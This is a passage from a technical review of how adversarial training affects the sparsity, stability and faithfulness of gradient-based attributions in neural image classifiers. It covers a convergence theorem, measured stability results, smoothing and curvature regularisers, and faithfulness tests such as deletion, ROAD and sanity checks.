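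The same split works for a score $f$ between 0 and 1, labels 0 and 1, and the loss $|f(x)-y|$, known as the $\ell_1$ loss. For label 0 the loss is $f(x)$, and the adversary raises it to the largest value of $f$ within the budget. For label 1 the adversary looks for the smallest value. The adversarial risk is therefore the natural risk plus $\varepsilon$ times

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) = \int \frac{\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)} f - f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,\mu_0(x)\,dx + \int \frac{f(x) - \inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)} f}{\varepsilon}\,\mu_1(x)\,dx$$

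where $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs within the budget, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the densities of the two classes. Total variation is a standard measure of how much a function goes up and down. This version is nonlocal because it depends on values up to $\varepsilon$ away. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, each fraction approaches the dual norm of $\nabla f(x)$, so the limit is the average dual norm of the gradient over the data:

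$$\mathrm{TV}(f) = \int \|\nabla f(x)\|_\star\,\big(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\big)\,dx$$

### Theorem 1 and its terms

Lunk and colleagues use this reformulation for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs,

$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max(0,\, w_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

They train on $n$ examples and minimise the average loss plus $\varepsilon_n\mathrm{TV}_{\varepsilon_n}$ plus weight decay. The weight decay term is $\lambda_n$ times $\tfrac12\sum_i(a_i^2 + \|w_i\|_2^2)$ and leaves the biases free. Theorem 1 states that as the data and the width grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a Bayes classifier. This is a function with the lowest possible expected loss, and if there are several, the limit is one with the smallest value of

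$$\mathrm{TV}(f) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}, \qquad \alpha = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient. The second contains the Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$, the smallest weight decay among networks of this kind, of any width, that represent $f$. For example, a single neuron with $a = 1$ and $w = (3,4)$ has weight decay $\tfrac12(1+25) = 13$. Multiplying $a$ by a positive number and dividing $w$ and $b$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The weight decay is smallest when this rescaling makes $|a|$ equal to $\|w\|_2$, and it is then $|a|\,\|w\|_2 = 5$.

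The Barron semi-norm measures how much a function's slope changes as well as how steep the function is. In one dimension, a straight line of slope 1 has a semi-norm of 1. A zigzag that alternates between slopes of 1 and −1 has the same average gradient norm, but each corner changes the slope by 2, so with ten corners its semi-norm is at least 20. For a linear score $w\cdot x + b$, the two terms reduce to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, the same penalty as in the one-layer analysis.

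The rates are

$$\frac{\ln^{3/2} n}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to 0, \qquad 0 < \alpha < \infty$$

The first condition keeps the total variation measured on $n$ samples close to its true value. The second comes from approximating the limit function with $m_n$ neurons, which leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{m_n}$. Both errors are divided by $\varepsilon_n$, so the budget must shrink more slowly than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate that Xie and Huo studied for one-layer networks.

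One permitted choice is $m_n = n$ and $\varepsilon_n = \lambda_n = n^{-1/3}$. The first ratio is then about 5.7 for a thousand examples and 5.1 for a million, and it drops below 1 only after more than ten trillion. Unknown constants multiply this ratio, so it doesn't estimate the error, but the theorem's guarantees may hold only for very large samples.

### How the limit selects a classifier

The proof subtracts the lowest possible risk from the training objective and divides the rest by $\varepsilon_n$, which does not change the minimiser:

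$$\frac{\text{risk} - \text{lowest risk}}{\varepsilon_n} + \mathrm{TV}_{\varepsilon_n}(f) + \frac{\lambda_n}{\varepsilon_n}\cdot\text{weight decay}$$

As $\varepsilon_n$ goes to zero, any excess risk becomes infinitely expensive. Only Bayes classifiers survive, and the other two terms choose among them.

An objective can converge at each fixed function while its minimisers converge to a point that does not minimise the limit. For example, let $G_n(u) = u^2$ for every number $u$ except $u = 1 + 1/n$, where $G_n = -1$. At each fixed $u$, $G_n(u)$ converges to $u^2$, which is smallest at 0, yet the minimisers $1 + 1/n$ converge to 1. Gamma-convergence rules this out. It requires that, for any sequence of functions approaching $f$, the objective values are in the limit no lower than the limiting objective at $f$, and that for some such sequence they converge to it. If the minimisers also stay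 within a bounded set, which weight decay ensures here, a subsequence of them converges to a minimiser of the limiting objective.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proved this kind of convergence for the total variation term, but it assumed a known data distribution and allowed arbitrary functions. Lunk and colleagues extend the analysis to finite samples, networks and general norms.

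### The toy problem

To illustrate the selection, Lunk and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset on the square from −1 to 1. In an inner square from −0.5 to 0.5, both labels are equally likely. Outside it, label 1 has a 90% probability to the right and below, and a 10% probability to the left and above. The best possible accuracy is 80%. Within the inner square, the data don't determine where the decision boundary should run.

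The experiment used networks with 2,000 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 points with a budget of 0.24. Natural training produced a highly irregular decision boundary that followed individual points. With total variation or standard adversarial training under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the boundary was much shorter and partly ran parallel to the axes. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so it has only one non-zero component along those stretches. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the boundary crossed the inner square roughly along its diagonal, where the gradient uses both features equally.

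The limit predicts the $\ell_2$ result, but the $\ell_\infty$ result follows from it less directly. The boundary has to connect the lower left corner of the inner square to the upper right one. An $\ell_2$ penalty is the length of the path, which is 1.41 for the diagonal and 2 for a path along two sides, so it favors the diagonal. An $\ell_1$ penalty is the horizontal plus the vertical distance, which is 2 for the diagonal, for the path along two sides and for every staircase between them. The same tie occurred in the earlier example with a move of $(1,1)$. The $\ell_1$ term therefore allows axis-parallel boundaries here but does not favor them, so something else must have led to them, such as noise in the 1,000 points, weight decay or the large budget.

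### What separates the theorem from practice

Theorem 1 establishes that the gradient's average $\ell_1$ norm is minimal, but not that any component is zero or small relative to the others. Sparsity is expected because $\ell_1$ penalties tend to produce it. Lunk and colleagues expect gradients to vanish at most data points and to be sparse near the decision boundary.

The objective also differs slightly from standard adversarial training. The two are the same for the error rate, and for the $\ell_1$ loss when scores stay between 0 and 1, but the networks in the theorem are not constrained to that range. With cross-entropy, standard adversarial training penalises the gradient of the loss, which is almost zero for confident correct predictions, whereas the total variation term still penalises the full score gradient. Lunk and colleagues conjecture that the original method has a limit containing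 the loss gradient, but they have not proved this.

Cross-entropy raises a more basic difficulty, even though Lunk and colleagues name it as a loss that meets their assumptions. It is strictly convex in the score, so the average of two different score functions always has a lower expected loss than the two have on average. At most one function can therefore be optimal, and the gradient term cannot affect which one is selected. The $\ell_1$ loss allows several optimal functions, but they can differ only where both labels are exactly equally likely. A continuous score must also pass from 0 to 1 within such a region, so one must lie between the two classes everywhere they meet. Otherwise no network function attains the lowest risk and the theorem is vacuous. The toy problem was designed to have such a region, but it only illustrates the idea and is not an instance of the theorem, because its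 class densities jump at the edges, which the theorem excludes, and its networks used cross-entropy.

In practice, the budget is fixed rather than shrinking to zero. The gradient penalty then trades off against accuracy and can remove weak but useful features, even without a tie between equally good classifiers. The first-order argument therefore probably explains the effect in the experimental networks better than the theorem does, though the theorem supports the role of the dual norm.

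The theorem also requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as the budget. If weight decay dominates, the total variation drops out of the limit, and if it is much weaker, the proof no longer works. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to deep residual networks, for which a suitable function space exists, but they know of none for other deep networks.

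### Sparse gradients and integrated gradients

The first-order argument and Theorem 1 concern the gradient at the data. IG uses gradients from the whole line between the baseline and the input, and most of that line is far from any training example. Adversarial training evaluates the network only within $\varepsilon$ of the training images. On the way from a black baseline to a photograph with at least one fully white pixel, only the last 3% of the line lies within 8/255 of the photograph. The total variation term likewise weights each gradient by the density of the data, so it barely penalizes steep and dense gradients where images are rare.

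This matters because, by completeness, the IG values sum to the whole change in the score from the baseline to the photograph. If adversarial training flattens the score around the photograph, that change has to happen elsewhere on the line between them, so the attributions come mainly from a region that the penalty hardly affects.

Even perfectly sparse gradients along the whole line don't guarantee a sparse average. For example, a network with four input features and eight ReLUs in one hidden layer can compute $f(x) = r_1(x_1) + r_2(x_2) + r_3(x_3) + r_4(x_4)$, where $r_i$ rises with slope 1 between $(i-1)/4$ and $i/4$ and is flat elsewhere. On the line from $(0,0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1,1)$, the gradient is $(1,0,0,0)$ for the first quarter, $(0,1,0,0)$ for the second, and so on. Each gradient has a Gini index of 0.75, the highest possible for four features. Their average, which here equals the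 IG attribution, is $(¼,¼,¼,¼)$, with an index of 0.

In a one-layer network this can't happen, because every gradient on the line is a multiple of the same weight vector. With a hidden layer, IG is also sparse only if largely the same features stay unused along the whole line, or if few features differ from the baseline. Lunk and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both leave IG to future work, so no theorem supports the gains in IG sparsity that Chalasani and colleagues measured in deep networks.

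## Stability measured in deep robust networks

In a one-layer network, adversarial training is the same as training with a penalty on unstable attributions, but this is no longer true once the network has a hidden layer. Chalasani and colleagues did not measure the stability of their deep networks' attributions. Other groups have, and most found that adversarial training makes attributions harder to change, though the size of the gain depends heavily on how stability is measured.

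### Why robust training might smooth the gradient

In 2019, Yeh and colleagues argued that adversarial training should stabilise gradient explanations in networks of any depth. For logistic loss and a twice-differentiable score $f$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y)\big] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|_\star + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla^2 f(x+\delta)\|\Big]$$

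The second term on the right measures how steep the score is, and the third measures its curvature, which limits how fast the gradient can change. Yeh and colleagues conclude that lowering the adversarial loss in effect penalises both terms and so leads to small, smooth gradients.

The inequality does not support this conclusion, because it bounds the adversarial loss only from above. Low slope and low curvature are enough for a low adversarial loss, but a network can have a low adversarial loss without them. Take the score

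$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.001\,\sin(1000\,x_2)$$

Its gradient is $(1, \cos(1000x_2))$. This is $(1,1)$ at $x_2 = 0$ and $(1,-1)$ at $x_2 \approx 0.003$, so a tiny step turns the gradient by a right angle. Starting at the origin, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary with a budget of 0.1 can raise the score by 0.101, compared with 0.1 without the ripple. The slope and curvature terms add up to 5.2, because the curvature reaches 1,000. Removing the ripple would reduce their sum to 0.1 but barely change the adversarial loss, so adversarial training provides almost no incentive to remove it.

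The change in output along a straight line is the average slope along that line times the distance. Adversarial training limits this change and therefore the average slope. A gradient that alternates in direction has a small average, however fast it changes, because opposing slopes cancel. In a ReLU network the gradient changes suddenly because, as described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the output is piecewise linear and the gradient is piecewise constant.

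A bound on the slope limits changes in the gradient only weakly, since two gradients no longer than $M$ can still differ by up to $2M$. Adversarial training shrinks gradients, so it should also reduce absolute changes in them, though not necessarily changes in their direction. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states a stronger theorem, in which a limit on the slope also limits how much the gradient changes per unit of distance. The ripple is a counterexample, because its gradient is never longer than about 1.41 but changes at a rate of up to 1,000.

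### The first measurements

Yeh and colleagues also tested their prediction on MNIST, using the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. For each of 50 images, they drew 50 random perturbations within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 and recorded the largest change in the attribution. The gradients in the table are multiplied by the input.

| Attribution | Natural training | Adversarial training |
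|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 2.05 | 0.16 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.11 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled inputs, and Square, Yeh and colleagues' own method, fits the attribution to the effect of removing square patches. Every method became more stable, but the elevenfold improvement for gradients is probably exaggerated. Yeh and colleagues report scaling each attribution to length 1 before comparing. Two vectors of Euclidean length 1 can differ by at most 2, but two of the values for natural training are larger. The corresponding values for a naturally trained MNIST network elsewhere in the paper are 0.56 for gradients and 0.47 for IG. If the larger values come from unscaled attributions, part of the improvement reflects smaller gradients. KernelSHAP and Square have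 the same values for natural training in both places, and their improvements of about a third and a half are more believable.

Because the perturbations are random, all these values are only lower bounds on the worst change.

### Penalising unstable attributions directly

Chen and colleagues tested robust networks against deliberate attacks on their attributions. They also trained networks with an explicit penalty, *Robust Attribution Regularization*, whose general form is

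$$L(x,y;w) + \lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{L_y}_h(x,x')\big)$$

The attribution divides the change in loss between $x$ and the worst nearby input $x'$ among the units of a layer $h$, which may be the input itself. The function $s$ measures the size of that attribution, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Particular choices give known training methods:

| Size function $s$ | Other choices | Result |
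|---|---|---|
| Sum of the attributions | $\lambda = 1$ | Adversarial training |
| $\ell_1$ norm | Replace the average gradient in IG by the gradient at $x$; $\lambda$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ | Input-gradient penalty |
| $\ell_1$ norm | Use the loss itself as layer $h$; $\lambda = 1$ | Natural loss plus the largest change in loss, up or down |
| $\ell_1$ norm | Attribute to the input features | IG-NORM |
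| Sum plus $\beta$ times the $\ell_1$ norm | Attribute to the input features; $\lambda = 1$ | IG-SUM-NORM |

The first row follows from completeness. Unlike the sum, the $\ell_1$ norm does not let positive and negative attributions cancel. A variant of the objective lets the adversary shift the whole data distribution at a limited average cost instead of perturbing each example within a fixed budget. When the size function is the sum, this variant reduces to an existing method for distributional robustness.

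Training alternates between two steps. Projected gradient descent searches for an $x'$ with a large penalty, and a gradient step then updates the weights with $x'$ held fixed. Both steps differentiate IG, which already contains first derivatives, so they need second derivatives of the network.

Chen and colleagues then attacked the IG maps of correctly classified test images with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, which changes the map but keeps the prediction. Each cell in the next table gives the top-$k$ overlap, then Kendall's rank correlation, between the maps before and after the attack. Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. The value of $k$ is 1,000 for Flower, a dataset of flower photographs, and 100 for the others.

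| Dataset | Natural | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6% / 0.18 | 62.6% / 0.24 | 71.4% / 0.28 | 72.5% / 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% / 0.46 | 46.1% / 0.63 | 59.2% / 0.62 | 72.1% / 0.67 |
| GTSRB | 54.2% / 0.68 | 68.9% / 0.75 | 74.8% / 0.76 | 74.0% / 0.77 |
| Flower | 8.1% / 0.50 | 55.9% / 0.78 | 64.7% / 0.76 | 66.3% / 0.80 |

Adversarial training alone improved both measures on all four datasets. Neither measure depends on the scale of the attributions, so smaller gradients cannot explain the gains. This result is the best evidence that adversarial training makes a deep network's attributions more stable under attack.

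However, the gains vary by dataset. On Flower, adversarial training raised the overlap by 48 points and IG-SUM-NORM added another 10. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised it by 7 points and IG-SUM-NORM added another 26. A network's predictions can therefore be fairly robust even when an attacker can replace more than half of the 100 pixels with the highest attributions.

Chen and colleagues' IG-SUM-NORM models consistently had more robust attributions than adversarially trained ones. They describe their models in general this way, but IG-NORM had a lower rank correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. Predictions were also usually less robust with either penalty than with adversarial training. On GTSRB, for example, accuracy under attack was 83.2% after adversarial training and 77.1% with IG-SUM-NORM. On Flower, however, IG-SUM-NORM raised accuracy under attack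 from 41.9% to 47.1%.

The penalty might achieve more if it were easier to minimise. When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the natural loss was typically about 1, but the $\ell_1$ norm of the attributions was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives are numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architectures are unsuitable.

Later methods penalised a different quantity. *FAR* (2020) presents a general framework in which IG-NORM compares the attributions at $x'$ and $x$ using $x$ as the baseline for both, so the attribution at $x$ is zero. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) gives the AdvAAT objective as the adversarial loss plus a measure of the mismatch between $\mathrm{IG}(x)$ and $\mathrm{IG}(x')$. AdvAAT is closer than IG-NORM to the original definition of stability, which keeps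 one fixed baseline. The 2022 paper adds its own regulariser to adversarial training and to two variants, TRADES and MART.

### Stable under noise, but less stable relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity and two forms of stability in the same networks. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST and residual networks for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. For each dataset they trained one network naturally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added smoothing block, keeping the other training settings the same. They averaged the explanation scores over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

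Adversarial training improved input-side stability, measured by structural similarity under Gaussian noise, on every dataset. For output-side stability, they used relative output stability (ROS), where lower is better:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;c\big)}$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the division in the numerator is feature by feature. Each cell below gives the Gini index followed by the ROS.

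| Dataset and attribution | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 / 11.03 | 0.74 / 13.12 | 0.73 / 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 0.77 / 7.26 | 0.83 / 9.19 | 0.82 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 / 2.33 | 0.68 / 2.55 | 0.67 / 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 0.61 / 4.25 | 0.71 / 4.48 | 0.71 / 4.36 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.51 / 2.74 | 0.53 / 2.88 | 0.54 / 2.77 |
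| Imagenette, IG | 0.63 / 5.56 | 0.66 / 5.60 | 0.67 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every attribution sparser but raised its ROS. The increase was 19% for gradients and 27% for IG on Fashion-MNIST, 9% and 5% on CIFAR-10, and 5% and less than 1% on Imagenette.

An attribution can become both more stable relative to the input and less stable relative to the output. Suppose a perturbation changes a naturally trained network's attribution by 40% and its logits by 0.8, a ratio of 0.5. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 20% and 0.2, the attribution changes half as much under the same perturbation, but the ratio doubles to 1. One would expect this pattern because adversarial training stabilizes the output directly and the gradient only indirectly.

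Some of the increase may come from sparsity. Because ROS divides by each feature's own attribution, small attributions can dominate it. If both entries of $(0.5, 0.5)$ change by 0.01, each relative change is 2% and the numerator is 0.028. If both entries of $(0.99, 0.01)$ change by the same amount, the second entry changes by 100% and the numerator is 1.0, about 35 times as large. Adversarial training creates many near-zero attributions, so it could raise ROS even if the absolute changes stayed the same. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the rise to fluctuations in the gradient, but their results are not enough to distinguish the two causes. Dividing the total change by the length of the whole attribution vector would help distinguish them.

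The test attack on CIFAR-10 was probably weaker than the stated training attack. The training budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255, yet the network's accuracy under attack was 54.3%, higher than Mądry and colleagues achieved at only 8 levels. On Imagenette, adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 lowered natural accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8% and raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6% to 12.2%. That network is hardly robust, which may be why its attributions changed so little.

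### Smoothing the feature maps

To reduce ROS, Bhusal and colleagues insert a block that blurs the network's intermediate feature maps. For a feature map $A$ it computes

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The fixed filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ replaces each value with a Gaussian-weighted average over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the same channel. A learned 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels, and the block adds the result to the original map so that fine detail can still pass through. The block is meant to damp small, rapid variations in the feature maps, which would otherwise make the input gradient fluctuate.

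The block left robustness almost unchanged. Accuracy under attack went from 67.7% to 66.8% on Fashion-MNIST, from 54.3% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.2% to 13.5% on Imagenette. Natural accuracy rose slightly on the first two datasets but fell from 70.8% to 66.6% on Imagenette. Sparsity stayed within 0.01 of its value without the block, and similarity under noise improved further, most on Imagenette.

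With smoothing, ROS is still higher than after natural training in all six cases in the table above, although Bhusal and colleagues write that smoothing restores stability. For CIFAR-10 gradients, the smoothing block improves ROS by only 0.01. Moving the block deeper into that network removes this gain, leaving ROS 0.23 or 0.24 above the natural value, compared with 0.22 for adversarial training without smoothing.

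Their comparison of filters incidentally indicates how noisy the results are. They set the standard deviation of the Gaussian from the image width, using $0.3\big((\text{width}-1)/2 - 1\big) + 0.8$. For an image 224 pixels wide this is about 34, but the filter covers only three positions in each direction. The Gaussian is practically flat over such a small window, so it should act almost exactly like the mean filter they also tested. Yet on Imagenette the two filters gave ROS values of 2.77 and 2.52 for gradients, and 5.59 and 5.03 for IG. These differences are larger than the effects of adversarial training on the same dataset, which were 0.14 for gradients and 0.04 for IG. Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain the Imagenette results. The evidence of a trade-off is stronger for gradients on Fashion-MNIST, where the two filters differ by 0.39 and adversarial training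 raises ROS by 2.09, and on CIFAR-10, where the figures are 0.05 and 0.22.

### How people rated the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps. Each student saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

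| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in the ratings. Smoothing added 0.34 points for sufficiency but only 0.06 for trust, which is statistically significant but negligible on a five-point scale. The students' preference for the smoothed version was clearer when they saw the three maps side by side. They described the maps from natural training as too noisy, and some complained that the maps from adversarial training alone missed structure around the object.

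Even the best average rating is only slightly above the neutral midpoint. The students also rated single maps without seeing how they changed after a perturbation, so their ratings reflect clarity, not stability.

### Training methods that reduce curvature

Robust predictions do not guarantee a smooth gradient, so several groups have tried to reduce the curvature directly. Wang and colleagues' method, Smooth Surface Regularization, adds the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian to the training objective. The Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue limits how much a small perturbation can change the gradient.

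In a ReLU network the logits have no second derivative away from the kinks, so Wang and colleagues use a closed-form approximation:

$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $W$ contains the gradients of the logits. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p_1(1-p_1)\,\|g\|_2^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The method then penalizes the squared norm of this gradient, with more weight on uncertain predictions. It captures the curvature of the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, but not the kinks where the gradient jumps.

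In their experiments on image classifiers, the method still made attributions harder to attack without a significant loss of accuracy. They measured the attacks' effect by top-$k$ overlap, rank correlation, movement of the map's centre of mass and cosine distance. None of these depends on the gradient's length, so the penalty must have done more than shrink the gradients, though it isn't clear from the formula how. They also found that attacks designed for one attribution method transferred less well to others when the model was smoother.

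*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proposes a less compute-intensive approach, training with a larger learning rate. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac12 k\theta^2$ for a single weight $\theta$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta k$, so $\theta$ converges to the minimum only if $k < 2/\eta$. Training with a larger learning rate therefore cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum.

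This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, but it carries over to the input because changing the input has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights. If $W_1$ is that layer's weight matrix, then

$$W_1(x+\delta) = \Big(W_1 + \frac{W_1\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}\Big)x$$

If the loss is flat in the weights, it should also be flat in the input, provided the weights are not too large relative to the input. The formal result also requires that training is close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that a ratio involving the sizes of the activations, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. Strictly speaking, the differentiability condition excludes ReLU networks.

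Mehrpanah and colleagues compared a larger learning rate with adversarial training, an explicit curvature penalty and sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat regions of the loss by taking an uphill step in the weights before each downhill one. They attacked gradient attributions of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette. The explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy, but training took about four times as long as with the larger learning rate, which gave competitive accuracy with little extra computation. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation also took more computation because they need a second backward pass.

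Mehrpanah and colleagues found that optimisation choices strongly affect the robustness of attributions and that earlier work rarely reports this. If naturally and adversarially trained networks were trained with different learning rates, some of the differences between them could therefore come from the learning rate. Bhusal and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, which rules this out for their comparison. Mehrpanah and colleagues compute attributions for log-probabilities, whose gradients nearly vanish for confident predictions, so their results may not carry over to attribution maps for logits.

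Larger learning rates can stabilise a transformer's gradients, but they often do not stabilise explanations based on its attention weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others. Softmax makes these weights sum to 1, and an attacker can move them further when the layer can concentrate them on a few patches. Larger learning rates increase the layer's weight norms, which lets it concentrate attention more and can make attention maps less stable. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with an unnormalised version, the larger learning rate also made attention maps more stable.

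## Whether sparse and stable attributions explain the model better

Attributions can be sparse, stable and complete but still describe the model incorrectly. Suppose a model averages 100 features, every feature of the input equals 1, and the baseline is all zeros. The output is 1, and each feature contributes 0.01. Suppose also that an attribution method always divides the output equally among the first ten features and gives the others nothing. These attributions sum to the output, as completeness requires, and have a Gini index of 0.9, while the correct ones have an index of 0. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, both sets of attributions can change by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. But setting the first ten features to zero lowers the output only to 0.9, not to zero as the method's attributions imply.

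These attributions lack faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* sorts measures of faithfulness by whether they penalise false negatives (features that matter but that the explanation omits), false positives (features that don't matter but that the explanation includes), or both. The invented method has 90 false negatives and no false positives, so it would incur no penalty under a measure that counts only false positives.

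### Deletion tests and randomization checks

A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, a few hundred at a time, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

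Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels. In the model that averages 100 features, every order of removal gives the same straight line, so a deletion test can't distinguish the invented attributions from the correct ones. The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues can, because it compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change, and averages the squared difference over many perturbations. Removing the ten features lowers the output by 0.1, but the invented attributions predict a fall of 1, so their squared error is 0.81, while the correct attributions have no error.

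Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a different check, in which they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the attribution maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't depend on what the network has learned. Plain gradients changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. The invented method would fail this check too, because it picks the same ten features whatever the weights are.

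A faithful map must pass the check, but an unfaithful map can pass too, since it can depend on the weights in the wrong way. The check can also mislead when many attributions are zero because of the input. If 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black and the baseline is black, integrated gradients (IG) gives those pixels zero attribution before and after randomization, so the two maps look alike even if their other attributions have nothing in common.

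### Faithfulness scores of robust networks

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared natural and adversarial training on ImageNet for five convolutional architectures, using nine attribution methods. They scored each attribution map on deletion, insertion and two localization tests. A map passes the first localization test, the pointing game, if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the main object. It passes the second, stricter test if a box derived from the map overlaps the human-drawn box by more than half.

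Robust networks did significantly better on both localization tests with gradient-based methods (plain gradients, IG and SHAP). The difference was not significant for methods that weight the last layer's feature maps, such as GradCAM, or for methods that cover or blur parts of the image. Someone who already uses GradCAM would therefore gain little in localization from adversarial training.

The other two tests gave opposite results. Robust networks did better on deletion with every group of methods, and naturally trained networks did better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to differences in the networks' confidence. On images that both versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly, the naturally trained one gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one gave it 0.56. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average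 deletion score.

Confidence alone can produce the contradiction. If the probability in both networks falls linearly to zero by the time half the pixels are deleted, and insertion mirrors this, then the maps are equally good at finding the important pixels.

| Test | Natural, confidence 0.89 | Robust, confidence 0.56 | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.14 | Robust |
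| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.42 | Natural |

Dividing each curve by the starting probability would give the networks equal scores on both tests. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare models that differ in confidence. Their study doesn't measure sparsity, so it concerns robust networks in general.

Bhusal and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using ROAD, a deletion test that fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours, and by tracking accuracy instead of probability. All three networks classified every test image correctly before any pixels were removed, so every curve began at 100%. The next table shows the faithfulness scores, where higher is better, beside the change in the Gini index for the same networks.

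| Dataset and attribution | ROAD, natural | ROAD, adversarial | Change in ROAD | Change in Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 0.32 | 0.31 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.03 | +0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 0.42 | 0.49 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Imagenette, IG | 0.33 | 0.40 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

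Bhusal and colleagues write that adversarially trained networks typically score higher on faithfulness, but this is true in three of the six cases. The gains in faithfulness also don't follow the gains in sparsity. Fashion-MNIST gradients became much sparser but very slightly less faithful, while IG on Imagenette became barely sparser but gained as much faithfulness as any attribution in the table. Six pairs are too few to rule out a connection, but they don't support using the Gini index as a substitute for a faithfulness test.

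Even these scores depend on both the quality of the map and the fragility of the network. If a network's accuracy collapses when any pixels are removed, it will score well on ROAD with any map. Comparing each curve with one for pixels removed in random order would separate the two effects. The difficulty extends beyond ROAD. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

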